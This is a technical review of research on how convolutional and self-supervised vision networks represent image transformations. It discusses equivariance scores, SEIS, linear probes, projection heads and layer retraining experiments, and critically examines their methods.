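Rotated copies of a feature are especially common in early layers. In the middle layers, they become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. This is plausible because dogs in photographs face either way but are seldom upside down. Copies of a feature at different sizes tend to be in different layers, with small circle detectors in early layers and large ones later, so a search within a single layer would miss this arrangement.

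The weights between layers show how the network combines transformed copies of a detector into an invariant one. A detector for small circles receives input from line detectors at many angles, and its weights for each are rotated versions of the same pattern, so it responds to a circle however the image is turned. Similarly, left-facing and right-facing dog head detectors feed a detector that responds to both. Both combinations are more flexible versions of taking the maximum over four channels. The reverse also occurs, as some channels that respond equally at all angles feed groups of rotated detectors. InceptionV1 therefore has no single boundary between earlier equivariant layers and later invariant ones.

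Olah and colleagues chose clear examples by hand, so their work doesn't show what share of a layer behaves this way. They acknowledge that some groups lack a copy and that others are only approximately equivariant. To test their interpretation, they trained a network in which half of the channels had to come in 16 rotated copies. They didn't try to tune it, so its accuracy was very poor, but it learned many of the same groups, including curve detectors, which makes it less likely that they had imagined the groups.

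They also found groups that detect one pattern in different colours, as far as InceptionV1's seventh or eighth layer. Sun measured this kind of equivariance in other pretrained networks by changing an object's hue in steps around the colour wheel. The activations traced a closed loop, and waves that repeat once or twice per turn accounted for 84% to 88% of its variation. Maps based on these waves predicted the activations for a new hue to within 0.17% to 0.40%, over ten times more accurately than assuming no change. Untrained networks had even more of this regularity, so much of it comes from the image and the architecture. In all four networks Sun tested, the maps worked less well in deeper layers.

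### Searching for the matching channel

Bruintjes and colleagues score each channel by searching for copies of it. They rotate every channel's activations for the original image by the same angle as the image, then compare them with one channel's activations for the rotated image. The highest Pearson correlation is that channel's equivariance score. For the invariance score, they compare the channel only with itself. The four edge detectors would get perfect equivariance scores but poor invariance scores.

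Their printed formula for invariance does not rotate the original grid. But their hand-built network with rotationally symmetric filters got a perfect invariance score even though its activations turn with the image, so they probably rotated the grid for both scores. If so, "invariance" before the global pooling again means that a pattern moves with the image but stays in its channel.

The equivariance score cannot be lower than the invariance score, because the search includes the channel itself. It can also be high by chance, because the best of 20 correlations with unrelated channels will usually be well above zero, and Bruintjes and colleagues do not subtract a chance level. Comparisons between networks with the same number of channels are therefore more reliable than the gap between the two scores.

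#### Rotated digits

To find out whether the task affects equivariance, Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on three versions of MNIST. They left out the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8, which look too much like rotated copies of themselves or of each other. In the first version, all digits were upright. In the second, they were randomly rotated by a multiple of 90°, and the network had to classify the digit regardless of rotation. In the third, it had to classify both the digit and its rotation, so it had to keep information about the angle.

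In all three versions, rotation equivariance was much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers, and it fell with depth until the global pooling. This gap matches what Olah and colleagues saw too closely to be just a product of the search, although its size is uncertain. The scores did not visibly differ between the three tasks until the last part of the network, where they rose for both tasks with rotated digits. The early layers of the network trained to report the angle were not noticeably more equivariant than those of the network trained without rotated digits.

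#### Shifts, crops and width

Augmentation affected earlier layers in their experiment on shifts. They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one of several kinds of augmentation and measured its scores for diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image changes, both raised the scores in the middle, late and final parts of the network. Horizontal flips had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, lowered the score in the middle part.

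Equivariance and invariance scores were the same throughout this experiment. The network had not learned to represent different shifts in different channels. Convolution already moves each pattern within its own channel, and the crops apparently made the network better at preserving that behaviour despite borders and subsampling. But a network has to learn rotated copies of a pattern as separate filters, which may be why the digit and crop experiments gave different results for the middle layers. The two experiments also used different images and networks, so the transformation is only one possible explanation.

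Bruintjes and colleagues expected smaller networks to learn more equivariance, because they have less room for redundant features. They trained 40-layer networks with one, two, four and eight times the basic number of channels. The wider networks had lower equivariance scores for shifts, except in the final part of the network, where the invariance was about the same. Searching through more channels would have raised the wide networks' scores by chance, so the search probably doesn't explain the difference.

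#### Inner layers and the output

They also measured equivariance in six networks pretrained on ImageNet. Networks with higher translation equivariance in the early and middle layers tended to be more accurate, and in the final part, ranking the networks by translation equivariance gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Rotation equivariance had little relationship with accuracy before the global pooling. These results are weak evidence that equivariance causes higher accuracy, because there were only six networks and they differed in many ways.

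The same six networks provide better evidence that a network's output is a poor guide to how equivariant its inner layers are. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the most rotation equivariance before the global pooling and the least in the final part. The vision transformer and the two EfficientNets had little in the inner layers but the most at the end. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl show mathematically that an equivariant network need not consist of equivariant layers, but they conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will have them. The six networks do not refute this conjecture, because they were not trained to be equivariant to rotation.

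### Comparing whole layers with SEIS

Matching channels one to one misses cases where a rotation turns one channel into a mixture of several. Lin and colleagues designed SEIS (subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores, February 2026) to compare a layer's activations together, without training a map or knowing the transformation.

The calculation starts with two tables of activations, one for the original images and one for the transformed copies. A singular value decomposition of each table finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and the method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The method then pairs directions from the two tables so that the values along them correlate as strongly as possible. If the paired values correlate perfectly, a linear map connects the two tables, and the equivariance score is 1. The invariance score is high only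 if the paired directions are also the same.

Suppose a layer has three channels with two positions each. The original image gives (4, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), and its shifted copy gives (0, 4), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The channels vary only along the direction (1, 0) for the original and (0, 1) for the copy. The values along these directions are 4, 2 and 1 for both images, so they correlate perfectly and the equivariance is 1. The directions are at right angles, so the invariance is 0.

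#### Depth and augmentation

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, equivariance started at about 0.95 and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. ResNets with 50 and 101 layers showed the same trends, which appeared within the first few epochs of training. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also lost equivariance with depth, but its invariance stayed low in the middle layers and recovered only slightly at the output.

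These results match the usual expectation much better than the 2019 normalized variances did, where early layers often looked the most invariant. The two measures can disagree because early activations may change little compared with the differences between photographs, which gives a low normalized variance, and still change in direction, which gives a low SEIS invariance.

Augmentation raised the invariance of the ResNet-18's deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62. A layer can therefore become more invariant without losing equivariance. This is possible because invariance is a special case of equivariance, and because a layer's response to a transformation can become smaller and more regular at the same time.

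Without augmentation, the deepest layer's invariance is 0.28 in this comparison but 0.34 in the depth profile. This difference of 0.06 is nearly half of the 0.13 that augmentation added. It could come from a different training run, other test transformations or a small amount of standard augmentation in the depth experiment. Only the increase from 0.28 to 0.41 is a fair estimate of the effect of augmentation, because both values come from the same experiment, and repeated runs are still needed to rule out chance.

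#### The choice of axes

The invariance score depends on comparing directions in the same coordinates. Singular value decomposition chooses new axes for each table. In the example with three channels, the first axis is (1, 0) for the original and (0, 1) for the copy. Describing each direction in its own table's axes would make both "one step along the first axis", so the score would indicate perfect invariance even though the activations had moved to a different position.

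Separate axes could also make a stable layer look unstable. If two directions have almost equal variance, a tiny change in the activations can swap their order. A direction that has hardly moved would then be (1, 0) in one table's axes and (0, 1) in the other's, so its measured invariance would be 0.

The SEIS score that Schlesinger and colleagues computed probably compares directions in common coordinates. When they rotated the grid of positions, which is like the shift in the example, SEIS classified the result as re-encoded. Separate axes would have made it look unchanged. They also compared a set of activations with itself and got a score of 1 for both equivariance and invariance, but separate axes would give the same scores, since two identical tables have identical axes.

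#### Rotations that move activations between channels

The same test exposed a more serious limitation when Schlesinger and colleagues applied SEIS to steerable networks, in which rotating the image both turns the grids and mixes the channels in a known way. SEIS classified the information as destroyed, even though these networks are equivariant by design. This would be expected if the method pairs the two tables channel by channel and allows only positions to be recombined.

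The same problem would arise with the four edge detectors. A quarter turn moves their activations to other channels, and SEIS could miss a rule as simple as "move one channel along". Some of the fall in equivariance with depth may therefore come from networks storing orientation in channels instead of positions. Schlesinger and colleagues also scored pairs of unrelated images and got 0.14 for equivariance and 0.08 for invariance. If unrelated images score similarly in the ResNet-18, the invariance of 0.11 in its first layers is hardly above chance.

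Their own approach uses the fact that in an equivariant layer, the activations for an image and its rotated copy determine each other completely. They tested this on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, using normalized mutual information, which is 1 if each set of outputs determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. A filter that treats all directions alike scored 1 for rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°. A filter for left-right edges scored 0.195 for 90° and 270° but 1 for 180°, because a half turn only reverses the sign of its output.

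Normalized mutual information is impractical for real layers because almost every image produces unique activations, which then appear to determine everything. For these layers, Schlesinger and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the images' activations are to each other before and after the transformation. If a rotation only reorders the channels, images that had similar activations still do, and CKA is 1. By this measure, augmentation increased equivariance in the final layer for most of the networks and tasks they tried, but not for colouring black-and-white photographs.

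However, CKA can stay high even when a network becomes less equivariant. When Schlesinger and colleagues subsampled the activations of a steerable network, its equivariance error rose from 0.13 to 0.22, while CKA remained above 0.999. The subsampling changed every activation slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact. A network can therefore have a high CKA and still have the kind of aliasing that makes networks sensitive to small shifts.

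#### Equivariance that returns

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, rather than one label to the whole image as a classifier does, so their output has to move with the image. They usually consist of an encoder, which shrinks the grids like an ordinary classifier, and a decoder, which enlarges them again. Lin and colleagues trained such networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with labelled outlines, using a ResNet-50 as the encoder.

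Lin and colleagues compared encoders trained for classification, for segmentation and for both at once. At the end of the encoder, the one trained for both tasks scored highest on equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22), while the one trained only for classification scored lowest on both. They attribute the classification encoder's low scores to its global average pooling, which makes the loss insensitive to where a pattern is. This is a plausible explanation for the low equivariance, but it is less clear why it would also lower invariance, unless the positions of the activations had become irregular.

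In a fully convolutional decoder, which works only from the encoder's final output, equivariance fell steadily from layer to layer, but in a U-Net decoder it fell at first and then recovered strongly in the later layers. The U-Net has skip connections that copy activations directly into the decoder from early encoder layers, which were still strongly equivariant, so the decoder didn't have to reconstruct spatial detail that the encoder had lost.

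## Which layers reveal how an image was transformed

Decodability is how accurately a simple model can identify a transformation from a layer's activations. The simple model is usually a linear probe, a single linear layer that researchers train on the activations of a frozen network. To check whether a layer reveals rotation, for example, they run upright and rotated images through the network, train a probe to tell the two apart, and test it on new images. If half of the images are rotated, guessing is right 50% of the time, so an accuracy well above 50% means a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to detect the rotation.

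### Size of a change and readability

Even when a transformation changes a layer's activations only slightly, a probe can detect it perfectly. Suppose a layer has two activations, and for an upright image both equal the image's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 100. Rotating the image raises the second activation by 1, so (40, 40) becomes (40, 41). Over many images, the second activation has a normalized variance of less than 0.001, which is close to perfect invariance. But a probe with weights of −1 and 1 computes the difference between the activations, which is 0 for every upright image and 1 for every rotated one.

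A linear probe can fail to detect a transformation even when it changes the activations a lot. Suppose rotation changes the activations for one image from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and for another from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1). The second activation changes sign in both cases, so its normalized variance is 1. But a linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activations, can correctly classify at most three of the four cases as upright or rotated. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two activations can classify all four, because the product is 1 for upright images and −1 for rotated ones. So when a linear probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect.

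*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that real networks retain information about image changes that people often cannot see. The researchers trained linear probes on 47 frozen image networks to identify how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. On some vision-language models, which learn to match photographs with captions, the probes picked the correct JPEG compression level out of six more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

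A probe can also take the activations for both the original image and its transformed copy as input. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses such a probe to predict the transformation's settings, such as its angle, and treats the result as a measure of equivariance. This is a weaker test than fitting a linear map between the two representations, because the probe has to predict only those settings, while the map has to predict every activation.

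### Ranking two versions of a photograph

Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, tested which layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reveal common augmentations. They made two versions of each photograph, changed by different random amounts, and trained a linear model to tell which version had the larger value of a given property, such as zoom, aspect ratio or hue. They had the model rank the versions rather than estimate the amount because an object's scale is hard to define consistently across photographs.

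The networks were already trained on ImageNet, and their weights stayed frozen. Yan and Huang averaged each channel over its positions and fed the averages from all layers to the linear model, which gave each version a score f(x). If vᵢ and vⱼ are the true amounts for the two versions, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−sgn(vᵢ − vⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)))),

where sgn is 1 if vᵢ is larger and −1 if it is smaller. If the more strongly zoomed version scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31.

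Because the model is linear, whatever the two versions have in common cancels out, and the difference between their scores depends only on the difference between their activations. So the model can detect changes that are very small compared with the differences between photographs, provided the changes go in the same direction for most photographs. In the second example above, rotation lowers the second activation by 2 for one image and raises it by 2 for the other, so a linear ranking would be right exactly half the time.

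Yan and Huang used about 86,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a single marked object and enough space around it to zoom out, and set aside 21,000 for validation. They also tried two baselines without a trained network. One fed the raw pixels to the linear model. The other used the discrete cosine transform, which describes each 8-by-8 patch as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. Enlarging an object makes its details coarser, so this mixture might reveal the zoom. The table shows accuracy on the validation photographs, where guessing gives 50%.

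| Property | Pixels | Frequencies | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom in | 46.4% | 46.6% | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Zoom out | 51.8% | 52.4% | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| Aspect ratio | 54.9% | 57.7% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Hue | 65.0% | – | 71.6% | 66.0% |
| Saturation | 98.9% | – | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Contrast | 62.0% | – | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Brightness | 100.0% | – | 100.0% | 98.8% |

The linear model does no better than guessing the zoom from pixels, but it reaches 90% accuracy from ResNet-18's activations. The network computes those activations from the pixels, so they cannot contain more information about the zoom than the pixels do. The network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use, which is how decodability can rise from one layer to the next without any added information. For saturation and brightness, a weighted sum of pixels was already enough.

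The frequency baseline may be weaker than it needed to be. Yan and Huang averaged the frequency values over all patches. If they kept the plus and minus signs, most of the values would have cancelled out, removing any evidence of finer or coarser detail.

### Accuracy from early to late blocks

To locate the information, Yan and Huang divided ResNet-18 into six blocks, from input to output, and repeated three of the tasks with activations from one block at a time.

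| Block | Zoom in | Aspect ratio | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 86.3% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 88.8% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 87.2% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 79.1% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 82.9% | 62.8% | 65.8% |

Yan and Huang argue that if a property is easy to read in early layers and harder in later ones, the network has "normalized away" the differences that augmentation introduces. They would call it specialization if late layers retained the property, by analogy with how the last layer specializes in classes. They also suggest that ResNet-50's lower scores may mean that more accurate networks normalize more thoroughly.

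The word "away" is too strong for zoom, because the last block still ranks it correctly 82.9% of the time. This block keeps more than three quarters of the first block's advantage over guessing, which would give 50%. The argument fits aspect ratio much better, since accuracy falls from 88.8% in the third block to 62.8% in the last.

For hue, some of the decline may come from the probe overfitting. Its accuracy on the training photographs rose from 75.1% in the first block to 82.1% in the last, while its validation accuracy fell. ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last layers, compared with 64 in its first, so a probe on the late layers has more weights to memorise its training examples. Overfitting can't explain the results for zoom and aspect ratio, where training accuracy was also lower in the last block than in the middle ones.

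The probe on all layers had the third block's activations among its inputs, yet it ranked aspect ratio correctly only 80.9% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the probe on the third block alone. The way a probe trains can evidently lower its accuracy by about eight percentage points, so ResNet-50's lower scores are weak evidence that it normalizes more. Yan and Huang first suggest that the scores are lower because ResNet-50 gives the probe too many inputs.

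#### What averaging removes

Averaging over positions could also produce the drop for aspect ratio. Suppose a late channel is active wherever part of a dog appears. The dog covers two rows of three positions in a stretched photograph and three rows of two in a squeezed one. The channel's pattern of activity reflects the dog's proportions, but its average is the same in both cases. In early layers, stretching changes the slant of edges, which changes the balance between channels that detect different orientations, and that change remains after averaging. The drop may therefore partly mean that late layers store shape in positions instead of channels.

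Yan and Huang averaged to keep the probe from relying on trivial clues, such as how much of the grid an object covers. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the accuracy for zooming out.

#### What probe weights show

They also tried to locate the information using the weights of the probe on all layers. They multiplied each weight by the standard deviation of its input and treated the product as a measure of importance. By this measure, early layers were the most important for every property, though the important layers were slightly later for contrast, aspect ratio and zoom than for brightness and saturation.

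Weights are a poor guide to importance when inputs are correlated, as the activations of neighbouring layers usually are. If two channels are identical, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions but different rankings of importance. An input that is useless on its own can also receive a large weight. In the brightness example, the first activation does not change when the image rotates, but the probe gives it as large a weight as the second to subtract the brightness. The tests of single blocks are better evidence because they avoid comparing weights across layers.

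#### The missing comparison

Yan and Huang did not test a network trained without the augmentations, so their results do not show that augmentation causes the decline. Learning to tell classes apart might be enough to make late layers lose information about the aspect ratio, and so might pooling and striding. Yan and Huang also note that a more complex probe might recover the transformations from late layers alone.

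In a final experiment, they trained a network to rank aspect ratios without class labels, then trained it to classify ImageNet photographs. It did no better than a network that started from random weights. They take this as support for the view that encoding augmentations isn't useful in itself and that normalizing them is the desired effect. But they tested only aspect ratio, which can already be identified 86% of the time from the second block of an ordinary classifier, so the ranking task may have taught the later layers very little.

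### One architecture with different training

The closest work to the missing comparison is on JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained several ResNet-50s on differently processed versions of ImageNet and used linear probes to predict the compression settings from the networks' activations.

In one version of the experiment, every training image was recompressed with one of 22 settings, chosen at random regardless of class, which is close to using compression as augmentation. Probes on the trained network's features identified the compression only slightly better than guessing, and less well than probes on a network trained on the original images. In other versions, each class had its own setting, which was applied to a chosen share of its images. The larger this share, the more the network's features revealed about compression.

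Stojnić and colleagues also probed the five blocks of three of these networks. In all three, the probes were already accurate after two blocks and improved after the third. In the deeper blocks, probe accuracy fell in the network trained on the original images but kept rising in the one where compression was a strong clue to the class. The third network was trained on the original images with extra colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring, and its activations revealed less about compression.

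The three networks had the same architecture, so pooling and striding alone do not determine whether late layers lose the information. This supports Yan and Huang's idea that a network learns to remove differences that do not help it classify. It also gives some evidence that augmentation contributes, although all three networks were trained with RandAugment, which changes images at random. In a separate test on trained networks, leaving out some of RandAugment's changes usually made compression and other traces easier to read. These traces are far subtler than a change of zoom or angle, so geometric transformations might behave differently.

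### Properties that peak in the middle

Yan and Huang conclude that early layers are the most predictive, although aspect ratio was easiest to read in the third of six blocks. A probe that needs information about an object's shape may do best even later. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) showed vision transformers pairs of pictures of an object from different viewpoints. In half of the pairs, the second picture showed the object mirrored. They then used a small nonlinear network to classify the object as mirrored or only rotated, based on one layer's activations.

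Accuracy typically reached a plateau in the middle layers and declined towards the last layers. Transformers trained on class labels did worse than most of those trained without them, perhaps because this training rewards ignoring the viewpoint. When the figures were made of blocks and could be rotated without restriction, only the largest version of DINOv3 could solve the task, and only around layer 18. The task is harder than reading an angle because it also requires comparing shapes.

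Information about a transformation sometimes persists into the later layers. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, showed stripes at two angles to two macaques and tried to read the angle from brain scans. Accuracy was about 66% in the first visual area of the cortex and 59% to 60% in the last areas, compared with 50% for guessing. In those last areas, the parts that responded to several categories of object carried more information about the angle than those that specialised in one. Karami and colleagues found the same pattern in several convolutional networks.

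### Readable information that a model does not use

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) compares linear probes with the answers of three vision-language models that take a pair of images and a question about rotation. Probes on three layers of the image-processing part scored 98 to 99 at detecting whether an object had rotated, where 100 is perfect and 0 is about chance. They averaged only 28 to 30 at identifying the approximate angle, but often did better than the models' own answers, by up to 41 points in one layer.

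The same paper checked for memorisation by training the probes on random angle labels. Their scores fell slightly below 0, so the original scores reflected real information about the angle. Such checks matter because probes can memorise many of their training examples, as Yan and Huang's did. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) likewise reports that linear probes could distinguish nine rotation angles using pairs of handwritten characters, with accuracy well above the 11% expected from guessing, but complete vision-language models failed to use this information.

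Compression traces influence how images are classified. Stojnić and colleagues classified test images by finding the training images with the most similar activations. They measured accuracy when images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and again when images of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy was larger in networks that had learned to associate compression with class.

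### Self-supervised networks and the layers they discard

Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR use a loss that directly rewards invariance, unlike an ordinary classifier's loss. They make two augmented copies of each unlabelled image and train the network to give them similar outputs, while keeping the outputs for different images apart. Researchers then usually discard the last few layers, called the projection head, where the loss enforces invariance, and use the activations of the remaining layers, called the trunk or backbone.

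In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50s with a three-layer head on ImageNet and used linear probes to read the class from different layers. With self-supervised training, probes on the trunk were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than probes on the end of the head. The end of the head did better when the networks were trained on class labels in the ordinary way.

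They also tested which layers reveal how a scene was set up. They rendered three-dimensional objects on a floor under a spotlight, varying the object's rotation, the floor's colour, and the spotlight's colour and position. They then trained linear models to estimate these settings from activations averaged over positions. In a network trained with SimCLR, the linear models estimated every setting more accurately from layers before the head than from layers inside it. They estimated the object's rotation best from the fourth block of the trunk and the spotlight's colour best from the third.

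A second network was trained to predict the object's rotation. In this network, rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, while one of the spotlight's position angles was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. So no single layer is best for reading every transformation. The result also agrees with the compression experiments, in which late layers kept the information needed for the training task.

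#### How much the head removes

The projection head is more invariant to some transformations but not others. *Deciphering the Projection Head* (2023) compares the cosine similarity of activations for original and transformed images before and after the head. Similarity was higher after the head for the augmentations used in training, but higher before it for most other transformations, with Gaussian blur as the exception.

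In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) measured how rotation changes the activations before and after the projection head in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Measurement | Trunk | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared spread of an image's rotated copies | 0.0225 | 0.0010 |
| Distance between rotated copies | 0.211 | 0.044 |
| Distance between classes | 0.432 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy of class, linear probe | 52.3% | 37.6% |
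| Accuracy of class, nonlinear probe | 55.5% | 43.6% |

Relative to the distance between classes, the head brings rotated copies only about 1.2 times closer together, and with 15 images in the measurement, even this difference is uncertain. The distance between rotated copies shrinks 4.8-fold, but the distance between classes also shrinks 3.9-fold, so most of the reduction is an overall change of scale. Chaudhry describes the head as effectively annihilating the variation and emphasises that the spread shrinks about 22-fold, but this figure is larger because spread is a squared quantity.

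Shrinking the activations hides no information from a probe, because the probe can compensate with larger weights. Chaudhry proves that a head that is exactly invariant to small changes of angle retains no information about them locally. The trained head is only approximately invariant, so the proof does not establish that it has lost information about the angle. Training a probe to predict the angle would test this directly, but the probes in the table predict the class.

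Even so, those probes help to distinguish information that has been lost from information that is in a less convenient form. A nonlinear probe is 3.2 percentage points better than a linear one before the head and 6.0 points better after it, so the head has apparently put some information about class into a form that a linear probe can't recover. But the nonlinear probe also does 12 points worse after the head than before it, so the change in form explains only a small part of the decline unless a more powerful probe could recover the rest.

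#### Why the trunk is usually more useful

One explanation is that the head removes information the self-supervised task does not need, even if a later task needs it. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) develops this idea mathematically and concludes that a good head should filter out information irrelevant to the loss. In experiments in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024), the trunk's advantage grew as augmentation more often destroyed features the later task needed.

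Bordes and colleagues tested the explanation by changing which images the network was trained to treat as equivalent. They kept SimCLR's loss but paired different photographs of the same class instead of two copies of one photograph. The end of the head then became much better than the trunk for classifying ImageNet. Pairing each photograph with a similar one chosen by another self-supervised network reduced the trunk's advantage on several tasks. Training for invariance does not make the last layers worse if the later task doesn't need the differences they remove.

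The best place to cut the network also varied. After standard SimCLR training, the trunk was best for classifying ImageNet images, but the first layer of the head was best for satellite photographs and for CLEVR's rendered scenes. Bordes and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers instead of always discarding the whole head.

Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, found that the projection head also makes some information easier to read. Self-supervised training usually includes random crops, and two crops of one photograph may show different objects, such as a fork and food. Based on a trained classifier's labels, this happened in about 15% of crop pairs from ImageNet. Training the network to produce similar outputs for such crops teaches it which objects tend to appear together.

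Aubret and colleagues measured this by cutting objects out of their backgrounds and checking whether categories that often share a scene had similar activations. In a ResNet-50 trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method, the rank correlation was 0.04 at the end of the trunk, 0.22 in the first part of the head and −0.05 at the end of the head.

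## Retraining some layers to acquire invariance

Retraining some layers on transformed images while freezing the rest tests whether a network can learn to use information that a probe detects in its activations. It may also take less time than training a new network with augmentation.

### One layer at a time

Quiroga and colleagues ran this experiment for rotation in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2018 conference paper posted online in 2023. They trained a network on upright images and made copies of it. In each copy, they retrained a single layer, a group of layers or the whole network on images rotated by random angles between 0° and 360°. They then tested the copies on upright and rotated images.

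They used a simple network with two fully connected layers and an AllConvolutional network with none. The table lists the layers of the MNIST versions and the number of weights, including constants, that follows from each design. Filters are 3×3 unless marked "1×1". A 1×1 filter combines the channels at a single position.

| Simple network | Weights | AllConvolutional network | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
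| Convolution 1, 32 channels | 320 | Convolution 1, 16 channels | 160 |
| Convolution 2, 32 channels, max pooling | 9,248 | Convolution 2, 16 channels | 2,320 |
| Convolution 3, 64 channels | 18,496 | Convolution 3, 16 channels, stride 2 | 2,320 |
| Convolution 4, 64 channels, max pooling | 36,928 | Convolution 4, 32 channels | 4,640 |
| Convolution 5, 128 channels | 73,856 | Convolution 5, 32 channels | 9,248 |
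| Fully connected 1, 64 units | 401,472 | Convolution 6, 32 channels, stride 2 | 9,248 |
| Fully connected 2, 10 scores | 650 | Convolution 7, 32 channels | 9,248 |
| | | Convolution 8, 32 channels, 1×1 | 1,056 |
| | | Class convolution, 10 channels, 1×1, global average pooling | 330 |

The first fully connected layer has 401,472 weights if padding keeps the convolutions from shrinking the grids. Without padding, it would have 32,832.

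Retraining any single layer recovered some accuracy on rotated images. Retraining layers near the output generally recovered the most, and retraining a layer shortly before the last could restore performance. But retraining only the last layer recovered less than retraining only the layer before it. Both designs showed this pattern on MNIST, and the results on CIFAR-10 were similar, though accuracy was lower overall.

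Small differences between neighbouring layers may not be reliable, because Quiroga and colleagues describe only one base network for each design and dataset, and they used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training. They also list the retraining script as not yet available in their code's README, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

### Why the last layer recovers less

For the simple network, Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the first fully connected layer loses some of the information needed to recognise rotated digits. Suppose the layer before it has two activations, a for vertical strokes and b for horizontal ones. An upright line gives (5, 0), a line on its side gives (0, 5) and a dot gives (1, 1). A unit in the fully connected layer that has learned to tell upright lines from dots might compute a − b and apply the ReLU, which gives 5 for the upright line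 and 0 for both the sideways line and the dot. The last layer then can't separate the sideways line from the dot, however it is retrained. If we retrain the unit, it can compute a + b, which gives 5 for both lines and 2 for the dot.

However, low accuracy after retraining the last layer doesn't prove that the class information is gone. This layer computes weighted sums of 64 activations, so retraining it amounts to training a linear probe for the class, which can miss information that a nonlinear probe would find.

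For the AllConvolutional network, Quiroga and colleagues reason that the class convolution, a 1×1 convolution that reduces all the channels to ten, probably cannot recapture the invariance, while the previous layer can because it has many 3×3 filters. But in the design they describe, the previous layer also has 1×1 filters. Retraining it can still produce new nonlinear features, because it has about three times as many weights as the class convolution and is followed by a ReLU and another layer.

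The number of weights in each layer could explain much of the pattern in both designs, since it mostly grows with depth and then drops sharply at the end, much as the recovered accuracy does. In the simple network, the first fully connected layer has about 600 times as many weights as the last one, so it can adapt far more. Retraining the same number of weights in each layer could separate the effect of depth from that of size, but Quiroga and colleagues did not do this.

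### What the frozen layers must have kept

Quiroga and colleagues infer from the recovered accuracy that the earlier layers had kept the information needed to classify rotated images. The inference is sound because the retrained layer receives only the output of the frozen layers before it, and memorising the training images would not help it classify new ones.

They also make the stronger claim that the output of the first layers is enough to reconstruct the rotated images. Classification requires much less information. A layer whose output was only the number of closed loops in a digit could distinguish a 0 from an 8 at any angle, but nobody could redraw the digit from that number.

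The results also don't show that training on upright images taught the early layers anything useful about rotation. The raw pixels of a rotated digit already contain enough information to identify it, and convolutions with random weights might preserve most of it. Retraining the same layers on top of untrained, frozen convolutions would show how much the upright training contributed. Quiroga and colleagues leave open whether the network naturally learns equivariant filters or whether equivariance matters little for classifying rotated objects. Lenc and Vedaldi provide better evidence of equivariance with their maps for AlexNet, because they test for a single rule that works for all images.

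### From retraining to location

From these results, Quiroga and colleagues conclude that designers should add invariance at the end of a network if possible. But retraining shows where one can add invariance to a network that has already learned to classify upright images. When all layers train on rotated images from the start, the early layers can change too and the later layers can adapt to them, so the retraining results do not show where invariance arises in that case.

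Retraining one layer may make a different layer invariant. Suppose an early layer has two activations, and a frozen later layer adds them. The early layer outputs (5, 0) for an upright line and (0, 2) for a sideways one, because its second filter responds weakly. The sums are 5 and 2. Retraining the early layer strengthens the second filter, so the sideways line now gives (0, 5). Both sums are now 5, which makes the frozen layer invariant. The early layer has become less invariant, since the distance between its two outputs has grown from 5.4 to 7.1.

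Quiroga describes the same experiment for the simple network on MNIST in *Medidas de Invarianza y Equivarianza a Transformaciones en Redes Neuronales Convolucionales*, a summary of a thesis defended in 2020. Retraining only the convolutional layers, with both fully connected layers frozen, also restored the original accuracy. In the English overview of the thesis, Quiroga concludes that different sets of layers can encode invariance without affecting accuracy. So although the later layers are the best choice for retraining one layer at a time, they can stay frozen if several earlier layers are retrained together.

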